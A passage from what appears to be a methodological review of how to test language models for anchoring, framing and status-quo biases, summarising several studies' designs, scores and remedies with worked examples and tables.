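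The small model Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, had an average index of about 0.95 for the random numbers, so it came close to repeating them. The average was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Formal tests didn't confirm an effect of random numbers in gpt-oss-120b or Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Jhang did not run these tests on Qwen3-8B.

Jhang also dropped the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and for both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, because these models knew too many answers in a trial with ten other questions, six of them from SynAnchors. Questions that were obscure enough for the models of 2025 may be too easy for those of late 2026, so a tester should repeat the unanchored step for every new model. Without it, a low index is hard to interpret because, as Jhang points out, a model that knows the answer is right to ignore both sources, since even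 the "reliable" numbers were wrong by a factor of 1.5.

AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin and colleagues published in 2026, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several prompt pathways, according to Jhang. Plausibility and relevance can vary independently. A random generator may produce 450 for a quantity near 300, which is plausible in size but irrelevant, and a trusted source may give an absurd figure by mistake. To learn which one affects a model's answer, a tester has to vary the number's size and its source separately.

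The timing of a suggestion matters too. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) found that ChatGPT adopted a suggested price mainly when it matched the model's own recommendation. The largest effect came from a follow-up message, "Are you sure?", after which Claude often switched to the suggested price, even when that price was implausible. The switch could be anchoring or a tendency to give way when challenged. Sending the same challenge without a suggested price would help tell the two apart.

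### Measuring confidence before the anchor

The weighting formula predicts that a less certain model will move further toward the anchor. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found this pattern even with slot-machine numbers, which should have no weight. They asked six open Llama and Qwen models 50 questions. One question asked for Gandhi's age when he died, after a sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79.

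Owusu and Feldman compared the probabilities the model gave to nine possible answers with and without the slot-machine sentence. Their measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities. If the sentence moves 20 percentage points of probability from one answer to another, the distance is 0.20. They defined confidence as the highest probability the model gave to any answer without an anchor.

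An increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with a decrease of about 0.04 in the distance. After confidence was accounted for, accuracy made no detectable difference, so models that were confidently wrong resisted the anchor about as well as models that were confidently right. A tester who screens questions by accuracy therefore also needs to measure the model's confidence, using either its token probabilities or the spread of its repeated unanchored answers.

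Total variation distance doesn't show whether a shift went towards the anchor. In the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, only 50–64% of the shifts after a low anchor went towards it, compared with 78–86% after a high anchor. Random shifts would go towards the anchor about 50% of the time, so many of the shifts after a low anchor may be general instability.

Owusu and Feldman conclude that high anchors have a stronger effect than low ones. But their control version had no slot-machine sentence. If adding that sentence raised estimates regardless of the number in it, high anchors would look stronger than they are, and low anchors weaker.

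Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used a better control in a follow-up experiment, reported in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They kept the sentence and replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length. They used 100 questions with nine lettered options each and averaged the results over 20 random orders of the options. The shifts below are fractions of the options' range, which runs from the low anchor to the high one. The approximate linear index, calculated for this report, is the sum of the sizes of the two shifts.

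| Model | Shift after low anchor | Shift after high anchor | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 | +0.134 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 | +0.042 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 | 0.09 |

High anchors had a larger effect than low anchors in three models, but a smaller effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In SynAnchors, where the anchor came in a comparison question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an anchoring index of 0.46 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 0.39. The Llama model's drop from 0.39 to 0.09 suggests that much of its anchoring depends on the number looking relevant, although the two tests used different questions and answer formats.

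The number of options also affects the result. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of questions when given nine options, but on only 2% when given two. The results became more stable with at least five to seven options, so a multiple-choice anchoring test should offer that many.

*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* used a pricing scenario and found an anchoring index of 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. The other models gave the same answer every time, whatever the anchor. This result is hard to interpret, because those models may resist anchors in general or the scenario may have had one obvious price. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the models on more scenarios where their unanchored answers vary.

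### Negotiations and repeated scoring

Outside the laboratory, anchors usually carry some information, as when a seller's opening price gives a clue to what the seller will accept. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told AI agents acting as sellers to use anchoring in simulated price negotiations, and scored the outcomes with an objective and a subjective measure. They found that models were susceptible to anchoring, as people are, but that reasoning models were less so.

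Testers can also use the anchoring index for negotiations. If an item sells for £950 after an opening price of £1,200 and for £860 after an opening price of £900 (invented figures), the index is 90 / 300 = 0.30. Instructing the seller to use anchoring may also change its later offers and arguments, so a tester can isolate the effect of the opening price by scripting everything else the seller says. The tester can also tell the buyer that a computer chose the opening price at random, so that the price is not evidence of the item's value.

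Model judges meet anchors when a system asks them to score a revised text and includes the score from the previous round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, which they had screened to be of moderate to good quality. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

- with no information about earlier attempts
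- with a note that the text was a revision
- with that note, an attempt number and an earlier score

The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark of 4. The experiment used 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, condition and temperature, with four temperature settings, for a total of 192,000 evaluations. The table shows how the full set of details changed the average score and the share of texts that passed.

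| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 |
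| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them only just. The intervals are wide despite the many calls because Kapetanovic and colleagues correctly treated the 20 texts, not the calls, as the sample. The effect was small for code reviews, averaging −0.05, and between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other three kinds of text.

This experiment had no high anchor, so it can't produce an ordinary anchoring index. The judges may have moved their scores towards the low number, or they may have been stricter with a text that had apparently failed before. Nothing indicated to them that the earlier score was random. A real score from a competent judge would be evidence about quality, but a judge that uses it is still a problem in a system that needs independent scores.

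Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on messages from a compliance system, which people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had put 222 of these messages in the wrong category. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when given no earlier label, 23.0% when told only that this was a second review, and 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. When the researchers added a randomly chosen wrong label to another 219 messages, which the older classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. These results are stronger evidence of harm than the scores, because here the right answers were known.

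### Looking inside the model

Token probabilities can show whether a judge responds to the value of an earlier score or merely to its presence. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score one piece of creative writing. When the model wasn't given the details of an earlier attempt, the first digit of its score had a 93% probability of being 5. When it was given them, the first digit was almost always 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Under ordinary anchoring, an earlier score of 1.0 should have had a larger effect than one of 3.9.

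On a summary, however, GPT-4.1 did respond to the value of the earlier score. Its own score rose by 0.27 points for each point added to the earlier one, which is equivalent to an anchoring index of 0.27. The same judge can evidently react either way, so a tester should try several anchor values on several texts.

Other experiments trace the anchor's effect through a model's layers, the successive stages that process a prompt. Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They recorded the model's activations in a normal run, corrupted the input in a second run, and then restored the recorded activations at one point to see how far the original answer returned. Across ten questions, the anchor mattered only in the first half of the layers.

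Another possible explanation for anchoring is that, after answering "higher" or "lower" to a comparison question, the model chooses an estimate consistent with that answer. In the same experiment, the model's first answer had barely any influence on its estimate. This is evidence against the consistency explanation, although it comes from only six questions and one model.

Owusu and colleagues looked for the connections between components that make the anchor's option more competitive with the correct one. They ranked the connections by estimated contribution and kept the top 5%. Within each model, the sets for low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their connections, and a set found with one anchor worked almost as well for the other. This supports combining the effects of both anchors in a single index.

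The connections important to anchoring were in the early layers of the Llama models and in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models, so the result from Huang and colleagues doesn't apply to every model. Their location also changed with training. For low anchors, the top connections from Qwen2.5-7B accounted for 92% of the effect in that model, while those from its instruction-tuned version accounted for 29%. A developer who reduces anchoring by changing a model's internals would have to check the fix again after further training.

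Circuit studies can't settle whether anchoring is a bias, because a model also needs internal pathways to make use of a good hint.

### Testing the remedies

A remedy for anchoring also needs to be tested without an anchor, since the added instruction can itself change a model's answers. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran this control with GPT-4.1 on one summary. They tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asked for an analysis of each criterion before the score, and a warning to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers.

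| Instruction | Score without earlier attempt | Score with earlier attempt | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Chain of thought | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning raised the score by a similar amount with or without an earlier attempt to disregard, and the shift remained. Looking only at the scores with an earlier attempt would give the false impression that the warning had recovered about half of the lost score. Chain of thought made the shift larger.

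The warning worked better on the compliance messages. Under the ordinary prompt, the wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 points, but with the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label. It was unclear whether chain of thought helped. The compliance test used 219 messages and the scoring test only one summary, so the evidence that a warning can help is stronger than the evidence that it can't, though it comes from one model and one kind of message. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* found that neither chain of thought nor an instruction to ignore the anchor removed the effect in GPT models. Anchoring in that experiment was very consistent before either was tried, with only 11 of 162 differences between answers after high and low hints running in the wrong direction.

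Huang and colleagues tried a wider range of remedies on two small models. The table shows the percentage of questions they counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B, comparison | Llama-3.1-8B, slot machine | Qwen2.5-7B, comparison | Qwen2.5-7B, slot machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Request to think carefully | 38.3 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Background knowledge | 43.3 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
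| A second turn to refine the answer | 36.7 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased answers | 38.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 27.5 |
| Setting a standard before answering | 19.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |

Many of these changes amount to a few questions, since one comparison question is worth about 1.7 percentage points and one slot-machine question 2.5. Telling the model to set its own standard before answering gave the clearest improvement. It halved the share of anchored comparison questions for Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of slot-machine questions counted as anchored rose for both models. The slot-machine score ignores direction, so this rise may reflect less stable answers rather than stronger anchoring.

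Asking for several estimates has mixed effects too. Jhang had models give five estimates, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. The anchoring index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B, but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b, which had hardly any anchoring to correct.

In 2000, the psychologists Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer proposed that people can counteract anchoring by "considering the opposite", which means thinking of reasons why the anchor might be wrong. Huang and colleagues didn't include this among their remedies. To test it on a model, one could add the instruction to the high and low versions. The control version has no anchor, so it would ask for reasons why the model's first estimate might be wrong. A successful remedy would bring the index close to 0 without shifting the unanchored median. A negative index would mean that the model had overcorrected.

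Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt wherever the workflow allows. A system can store a score from the previous round without showing it to the judge. If the earlier score might be useful, the developer can collect an independent judgement before revealing it.

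## Testing for framing effects

A framing test gives a model the same facts in two wordings and checks whether its answer changes. Most of the work is making sure that both wordings state the same facts and deciding whether the change in wording justifies a different answer.

### Three kinds of frame

In 1998, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth sorted framing experiments into three kinds. Risky-choice framing describes the outcomes of a choice as gains or losses, as the disease problem does. Attribute framing describes one feature of something positively or negatively. Goal framing describes the consequences of acting or failing to act. Here is a pair of prompts for each.

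| Kind | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | 600 parcels are in a flooding warehouse. Plan 1 saves 200 parcels. Plan 2 has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. Which plan do you choose? | 600 parcels are in a flooding warehouse. Plan 1 loses 400 parcels. Plan 2 has a one-in-three chance of losing none and a two-in-three chance of losing all 600. Which plan do you choose? |
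| Attribute | A courier delivers 95% of parcels on time. Rate it from 1 to 7. | A courier delivers 5% of parcels late. Rate it from 1 to 7. |
| Goal | If you book before noon, you pay £90 instead of £100. Do you book before noon? | If you don't book before noon, you pay £100 instead of £90. Do you book before noon? |

People tend to prefer plan 1 in the first version and plan 2 in the second. They also tend to rate the courier higher when they read the positive figure. For the booking, loss aversion predicts more early bookings after the second version, which presents the £10 as an extra cost.

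For the risky-choice and goal versions, the score is a difference in shares, such as the difference between versions in the share choosing plan 1. For ratings, it is the average shift divided by the length of the scale. Neither score shows which wording moved the answer, because there is no neutral version. A third version that gives both figures ("95% on time and 5% late") can serve as one. If the average ratings are 6.0 for the positive version, 5.8 for the version with both figures and 4.0 for the negative version (invented ratings), the negative wording accounts for most of the shift.

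### Checking that the facts match

A simple check is to show each version to a different person, have both people list every outcome their version implies, and compare the lists. For the flooded warehouse, both lists should contain a guaranteed outcome of 200 parcels saved and 400 lost, and a gamble between saving all 600 and losing all 600.

The two versions may not describe the same outcomes, because "saves 200 parcels" can mean that at least 200 are saved, and "loses 400 parcels" can mean that at least 400 are lost. Someone who reads both phrases that way has a good reason to prefer plan 1 in the first version only. The original disease problem has the same ambiguity. Writing "exactly 200" and "exactly 400" removes it.

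The courier's two figures, which add up to 100%, are equivalent only if every parcel arrives. A lost parcel is neither on time nor late, so the prompt should say that none go missing. The negative version also replaces a large number with a small one, and the small number could act as an anchor. Using rates near 50%, such as 51% on time and 49% late, makes the numbers almost equal while keeping the change in tone.

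Goal frames are the easiest to get wrong. "If you insure the parcel, you get your money back if it is lost" doesn't imply "if you don't insure it, you lose your money", because the courier might pay compensation anyway. The booking prompts avoid this problem by giving both prices in both versions.

Templates make these checks manageable because one check covers every item built from the same pair. Real texts need checking one at a time, since rewording a real sentence can easily add or remove a fact, but they are closer to the input models get in practice. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky, 2025) uses real texts to compare people and models.

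One of the largest recorded framing effects comes from a pair that doesn't fully pass the check. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models a life-or-death vote between options A and B, asking each version 20 times. In the first version, a model that picks A survives, and a model that picks B dies if fewer than half of people pick B. In the second, B voters die if more than half of people pick A, and everyone survives if more than half pick B.

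Models picked B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second. When the 14 Claude models made a choice, they always picked A in the first version and B in the second. The share of B answers rose from 8.9% to 71.1% for the 18 GPT models, but only from 25% to 35% for the three DeepSeek models.

Wang and Zhang list the outcomes to show that the versions are equivalent, but the second version omits the outcome of an exact tie and the guarantee that A voters survive when A wins. A tie hardly matters when a whole population votes, but the missing guarantee could matter a great deal because it is the main reason to pick A. The 64.5-point shift is too large to dismiss, though part of it may come from what the models had to infer. A cleaner test would state every outcome in both versions and change only the emphasis.

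### What the choice of words reveals

The psychologists Sher and McKenzie argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) that two descriptions can state the same facts and still give a reader different evidence. For example, speakers are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns something about what the glass held before.

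The same can happen with the courier. Suppose a reader doesn't know whether 95% on time is good for a courier, and thinks it equally likely to be above or below the usual standard. Suppose also that people say "5% late" 60% of the time when a courier is below standard, but only 30% of the time when it is above (invented figures). The chance that this courier is below standard is then:

- after "5% late": 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 67%
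- after "95% on time": 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.70) = 36%

A lower rating after "5% late" would be a sensible response to that difference. A model trained on human writing could have learned the same association.

A shift between frames therefore shows that the wording affects the answer, but doesn't by itself show that the model is irrational. To support the stronger claim, a tester has to remove the information that the wording might carry. The tester can tell the model that a coin flip decided which figure to report, or supply the missing comparison, for instance by adding that the average courier also delivers 95% on time. If the ratings still differ, an inference about the speaker is a much less likely explanation.

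Even a reasonable inference can cause trouble. A courier writing its own brochure will choose the flattering figure, and a manager who asks a model for advice probably doesn't want the rating to depend on who wrote the brochure.

Source framing attributes the same statement to different authors. Bias is harder to identify in this case because the author may be relevant. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* includes a test of this kind, which it calls anthropomorphism. The test attributes a piece of subjective information to a machine or a human and asks the model how credible and accurate it is. GPT-4o scored close to zero, so the author made little difference on average. It would have been hard to call a large shift a bias without knowing which kind of author is more reliable on the subject.

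### A framing test with a computable answer

If the figures in a question fully determine its answer, the tone adds no useful information. Jhang built such a test from two groups of cases, with 60% of the cases in group A and 40% in group B. The positive version gives each group's success rate, the negative version gives each group's failure rate, and both ask for the overall success rate.

With illustrative success rates of 50% in group A and 40% in group B, the answer is:

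0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 40% = 46%

The negative version gives failure rates of 50% and 60%. The answer is still 46%, because 100% − (0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 60%) = 46%. If a model answers 46 to the positive version and 41 to the negative one, the framing gap is 5 points. The tester can also see that the positive answer was right and the negative one was 5 points too low. An ordinary rating test can't show this, because there is no correct rating for a courier.

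The two errors also help to explain a gap:

| Positive version | Negative version | Gap | Errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 41 | 5 | 0 and 5 | Negative wording lowered the estimate |
| 46 | 54 | 8 | 0 and 8 | The model gave the failure rate |
| 41 | 41 | 0 | 5 and 5 | The same mistake in both versions |

A tester who looked only at the gap would judge the second model to be the most biased, although it made a simple reading error, and would judge the third to be perfect.

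Jhang ran the test on four models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 120B and Spark X2.6), using eight matched pairs and asking everything twice. These are the averages in percentage points for four ways of answering:

| Way of answering | Error | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|
| One direct estimate | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic steps before the estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several candidate estimates | 0.08 | 0.16 |
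| Several candidate estimates with weights | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Arithmetic errors could produce the 9.22-point gap without any framing effect. Jhang measures the gap as an absolute difference, so random errors increase it. If the errors in the two versions were independent and normally distributed around the right answer, an average error of 7.89 would produce an average gap of about √2 × 7.89, or 11.2 points, which is larger than the observed gap. Reporting the signed gap (positive answer minus negative answer) would show whether negative wording consistently lowers the estimate.

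The negative version is also slightly harder because the model has to convert failures into successes. To check whether this matters, a tester can add two versions that ask for the overall failure rate, one giving success rates and the other giving failure rates. Errors caused by the conversion will appear whenever the question and the figures don't match, while errors caused by negative wording will appear wherever that wording is used.

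A model that passes this test may still show a framing effect when it has to evaluate something. For example, it could calculate 46% in both versions but recommend the treatment only when the prompt is worded in terms of success. Adding a recommendation question after the calculation would test for this.

### Why framing results disagree

The main results differ in size and even in direction:

| Study | Kind of frame | Models | Pairs of prompts | Result |
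|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Comprehensive Evaluation* | Attribute | 20 | 1,000 | +0.41 |
| Kraishan | Attribute | 7 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Bose, experiment not named | Risky choice | 1 | 2 | +0.02 in both |
| Bose, experiment named | Risky choice | 1 | 2 | +0.62 and +0.79 |
| Wang and Zhang | Consequences of a vote | 82 | 1 | 64.5-point shift |

The first two rows conflict most sharply, because Kraishan took the five pairs from the same benchmark. Both studies used attribute frames, so the kind of frame can't explain the difference.

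The small number of items can't easily explain it either. The averages for Kraishan's five items have a standard error of about 0.04, which is too small for any of them to have been positive. It would be surprising if five items drawn by chance all showed strong effects in the opposite direction to the average of the other 995.

One possible explanation is that Kraishan tested newer models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed them past neutrality. But the ratings are on a seven-point scale, so a score of −0.34 means the models gave ratings about two points higher for the negative description. For example, a courier with 5% of parcels late might get a 5, while the same courier with 95% on time might get a 3. It would be strange for seven models from four developers to all favor negative descriptions this strongly.

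A simpler explanation is the possible sign error mentioned earlier, in which Kraishan's formula kept a value of k meant for the benchmark's older one. Suppose a model gives the positive description a 5 and the negative one a 3, as people might. With k = 1 in both formulas, the scores are:

- older formula: (5 − 3) / 5 = +0.40
- Kraishan's formula: (3 − 5) / 6 = −0.33

One ordinary pair of ratings comes very close to both published averages, which suggests the models may have behaved alike in the two studies. Loss aversion also changed sign between the studies, from +0.33 to −0.59.

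This is only a suspicion, since Kraishan reports having set the signs correctly. A reversal across all the tests also wouldn't explain why anchoring stayed positive, unless the anchoring test sets its direction differently. Kraishan released the scored data, so anyone can settle this by checking which description received the higher ratings. Until someone does, the result is weak evidence that newer models reverse the framing effect.

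The near-zero result from Bose needs another explanation, because that experiment used risky choices. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B chose the certain option almost every time in both frames. A framing effect is hard to detect when nearly every answer is the same. The test would be more sensitive if the tester first improved the gamble until the model chose it about half the time.

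In an early experiment, GPT-3's response to framing depended on the odds. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) varied the gamble's chance of saving everyone in the disease problem. When the chance was near the original one in three, GPT-3 rarely took the gamble if the prompt described saving people, and took it more often if the prompt described deaths. When the chance was higher, it tended to gamble under both wordings.

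But a lack of room probably isn't the whole explanation for gpt-oss-120B. When Bose told the model to be sceptical and independent-minded, the share of responses choosing the certain option fell to about half in both frames. That left plenty of room for a framing effect, yet the effect was only 0.04 on the disease problem and −0.14 on an invented logistics problem. The instruction may have changed the model's behaviour in other ways, and Bose tested only one scenario of each type, but these figures suggest that the model shows little human-like framing effect on risky choices by default.

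The result changed when the prompt named the experiment. On the disease problem, the model chose the certain option in 99.4% of answers to the gain version and 37.5% of answers to the loss version, a larger difference than Tversky and Kahneman found in students. A framing score from a prompt that mentions a framing study may therefore measure whether the model has learned how participants are supposed to behave.

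Risky-choice results also seem to have changed over time. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) put the disease problem to three chatbots, and each chose one programme under the positive wording and the other under the negative wording. When the researchers retested Bard, Google's chatbot, in August 2023, its answers were consistent. Either a better model or more exposure to this famous problem could explain the change.

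The answer format also affects which framing effects a test can detect. A test like Bose's, which offers only a sure option and a gamble, can't detect shifts to and from noncommittal answers. Those shifts made up most of the effect in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*.

The evidence is strongest for attribute frames, where the 2024 benchmark showed a human-like effect across hundreds of scenarios. Switching between gain and loss wording seems to reverse few definite choices in recent models. The large effect in the voting test comes from a single pair of prompts, so it is weak evidence about goal frames in general.

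### Frames in tests for social bias

Framing effects can also distort tests for other kinds of bias. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) examined whether the wording of a question changes how much social bias a model appears to have, using eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

One test uses questions from BBQ, a benchmark of short scenarios involving people from different social groups. The scenarios in these questions don't give enough information to identify the right person, so the correct answer is always "Unknown". Some questions ask about a negative trait or action and others about a neutral or positive one. The bias score is positive when the model's wrong answers follow stereotypes and negative when they go against them.

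On average, bias was about twice as large with negative wording as with positive wording. On questions about disability, Llama-3.2-3B scored −13.3 with positive wording and 28.1 with negative wording. The average of the two scores, about 7, would hide that the model followed stereotypes under one wording and went against them under the other.

The direction of the framing effect depended on the task. In a second test, Lim and colleagues reworded requests that involved stereotypes and counted harmful replies. All eight models gave more harmful replies to the positive wording than to the negative wording. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rates were 8.8% and 3.5%. They explain that positive wording makes a harmful stereotype harder to recognise.

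Some of these pairs would fail a strict equivalence check. The paper opens with "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two framings of one stereotype. They are related, but someone can be both rational and emotional, so a model could consistently accept one and reject the other. The BBQ questions are better evidence, because "Unknown" is the correct answer under either wording.

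### What the remedies achieve

Lim and colleagues also propose a remedy called DeFrame. The model answers the question, rewrites it with the opposite framing, writes a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. This takes four calls per question. On BBQ, it reduced the framing gap by 92% and the bias score by 93% on average. Simpler instructions to be fair often lowered the average bias but left much of the framing gap.

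The full procedure isn't always much better than a plain request to revise. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap on disability questions fell from 12.3 points to 2.1 when the model only revised its answer, and to 0.2 with the full procedure. On gender questions, revision alone increased the gap from 3.9 to 5.1, while the full procedure reduced it to 2.5. On the harmful-reply test, the full procedure reduced the gap from 3.1 to 1.7 points, a drop of about 45%, far less than 92%.

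A model that answered "Unknown" to everything would show no bias and no framing gap on these BBQ questions. Anyone testing a remedy should therefore also include questions where the text does identify the right person, and check that accuracy on them doesn't fall.

For questions with a computable answer, asking for the arithmetic is cheaper and worked perfectly in Jhang's main test. The steps have to suit the problem, though. In a smaller experiment with three matched pairs, Jhang gave models a three-line template designed for updating a belief: a starting estimate, a shift due to the evidence and a final estimate. These are the framing gaps, averaged over four unusual answer scales such as 0 to 13 and converted to percentage points:

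| Model | Direct estimate | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 6.9 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.1 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.2 | 14.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | 21.9 | 11.4 |

The template helped one model but widened the gap in the other three. It also included an instruction not to copy the background percentages as the final estimate, which may have discouraged some correct steps.

The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Wang and Zhang reported separate results for replies given with and without thinking first. Without thinking, the share choosing B rose from 5.4% in the first version to 81.1% in the second. With thinking, it rose from 0.3% to 25.4%. The two groups contained different models, and replies without a clear choice counted as not choosing B, so thinking may not be the cause of the smaller shift. According to Kraishan, *The Bias is in the Details* found that the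 reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were less affected by framing than other models. Kraishan's own experiment found no reliable change in the framing score as models reasoned for longer.

The simplest precaution for a percentage is to give the model both figures, such as "95% on time and 5% late", regardless of who supplied the information. A developer can test this by reversing the order of the two figures and checking that the rating stays the same.

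## Testing for status-quo and default effects

A model that recommends staying with the current courier may be biased, or there may be a good reason to stay. A test for status-quo bias has to remove such reasons from the prompt, then check whether the recommendation switches to another courier when that one is labeled as current.

### What a default can contain

Suppose a company uses courier B and asks a model whether to change to courier A. At least five things could push the answer towards B.

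| What favours B | Example wording | Is it a good reason to stay? |
|---|---|---|
| A status-quo label | "You currently use courier B." | Not by itself |
| A default | "Courier B is already selected on the order form." | Not if changing the selection is free |
| Implied advice | "Your purchasing team made courier B the standard choice." | Yes, if the team knows the couriers |
| A switching cost | "Changing to courier A means retraining the warehouse staff." | Yes |
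| A preference for inaction | "Courier B will stay unless you cancel the contract." | Only if acting is worse in itself |

Real prompts rarely contain just one hint about whether the current option is good. Even "you currently use courier B" suggests that somebody once compared the couriers and chose B, and that B hasn't been bad enough to drop. The question can also suggest that the company is unhappy with B, since a satisfied company is less likely to ask about changing. The tester can block both inferences by adding that a coin flip decided which courier the company started using last week, and that changing costs nothing.

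The label and the default usually point to the same option. A tester can separate them by varying which courier the company uses now and, independently, which one it will get if nobody acts. If the contract with B lapses instead of renewing, keeping B takes an action. These are invented shares of answers choosing B:

| | B takes effect if nobody acts | A takes effect if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
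| B is the current courier | 70% | 60% |
| A is the current courier | 58% | 48% |

The rows average 65% and 53%, so the label adds 12 percentage points. The columns average 64% and 54%, so the default adds 10. A test that always makes the current courier the default compares only the 70% and 48% cells, so its 22-point effect could come from the label, the default or both.

### The swap design

The basic test puts the label on each option in turn.

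1. Write a choice between two options, T and O, where neither is clearly better and changing is free.
2. Write three versions: one with the label on T, one with the label on O, and a neutral one with no label.
3. Show each version with T listed first and with O listed first, which makes six prompts, each in a separate conversation.
4. Ask how likely it is that T is the better option, and average the answers over the two list orders.
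5. Subtract the average with the label on O from the average with the label on T.

Here are invented answers for one item, as the probability that T is better:

| | T listed first | O listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on T | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Neutral | 57% | 51% | 54% |
| Label on O | 53% | 47% | 50% |

The model gives T a 58% chance of being better when T has the status-quo label and a 50% chance when its rival has it, so the status-quo effect is 8 points. If the labelled option always came first, as it did in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire, the tester would compare 61% with 47% and report an effect of 14 points, 6 of which are position bias.

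The score doesn't use the neutral version, but the neutral version shows where the shift comes from. In this example, labeling T raises T's average by 4 points, and labeling O lowers it by 4. If the neutral average were 58% instead, labeling T would have no effect and the whole shift would come from labeling O. The neutral version also shows when a label can't add much, as with an option that the model already rates at 97%.

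If the model has to choose an option instead of giving a probability, the score is the difference in the share choosing T. A tester who knows only how often the model picked whichever option had the label can get the same score from that:

effect = 2 × share choosing the labelled option − 100%

A model that picks the labelled option 54% of the time has an effect of 8 points, and one that always picks it has an effect of 100 points. As a rough human comparison, the two lines that Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted to people's choices are 17 points apart at every level of popularity.

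### Early results that point both ways

Malberg and colleagues swapped the label in this way in their management scenarios and found a strongly negative average score across 20 models from 2024, meaning that the models tended to choose the option without the label. Jhang notes that Horton, Filippas and Manning instead found a preference for the status quo in their experiments, which use models as simulated economic agents.

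Jhang suspects that earlier prompts often mixed status-quo labels, preselected defaults and implied endorsements. If so, the two sets of experiments may have measured different things. The setting could also matter, because a manager who presents a current arrangement and an alternative may seem to want a change, and a model could reasonably respond to that. Stating in the management scenarios that the current arrangement was chosen at random would help to test this explanation. If the lean towards change then disappeared, it was probably a response to the manager's apparent wish for change.

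### Jhang's preregistered study

Jhang's Experiment E separates the label, the default and the advice. It is part of a larger study testing whether models judge better when they state five weighted estimates instead of one number. The other four experiments covered anchoring, hindsight, base rates and conjunctions (judging how likely two things are to be true together).

Jhang preregistered the hypotheses, the scoring rules and the smallest effects worth caring about, publishing them on 22 October 2026, before the main runs began. Preregistration stops a researcher from picking the most striking of many comparisons afterwards. For Experiment E, the smallest effect worth caring about was 5 percentage points.

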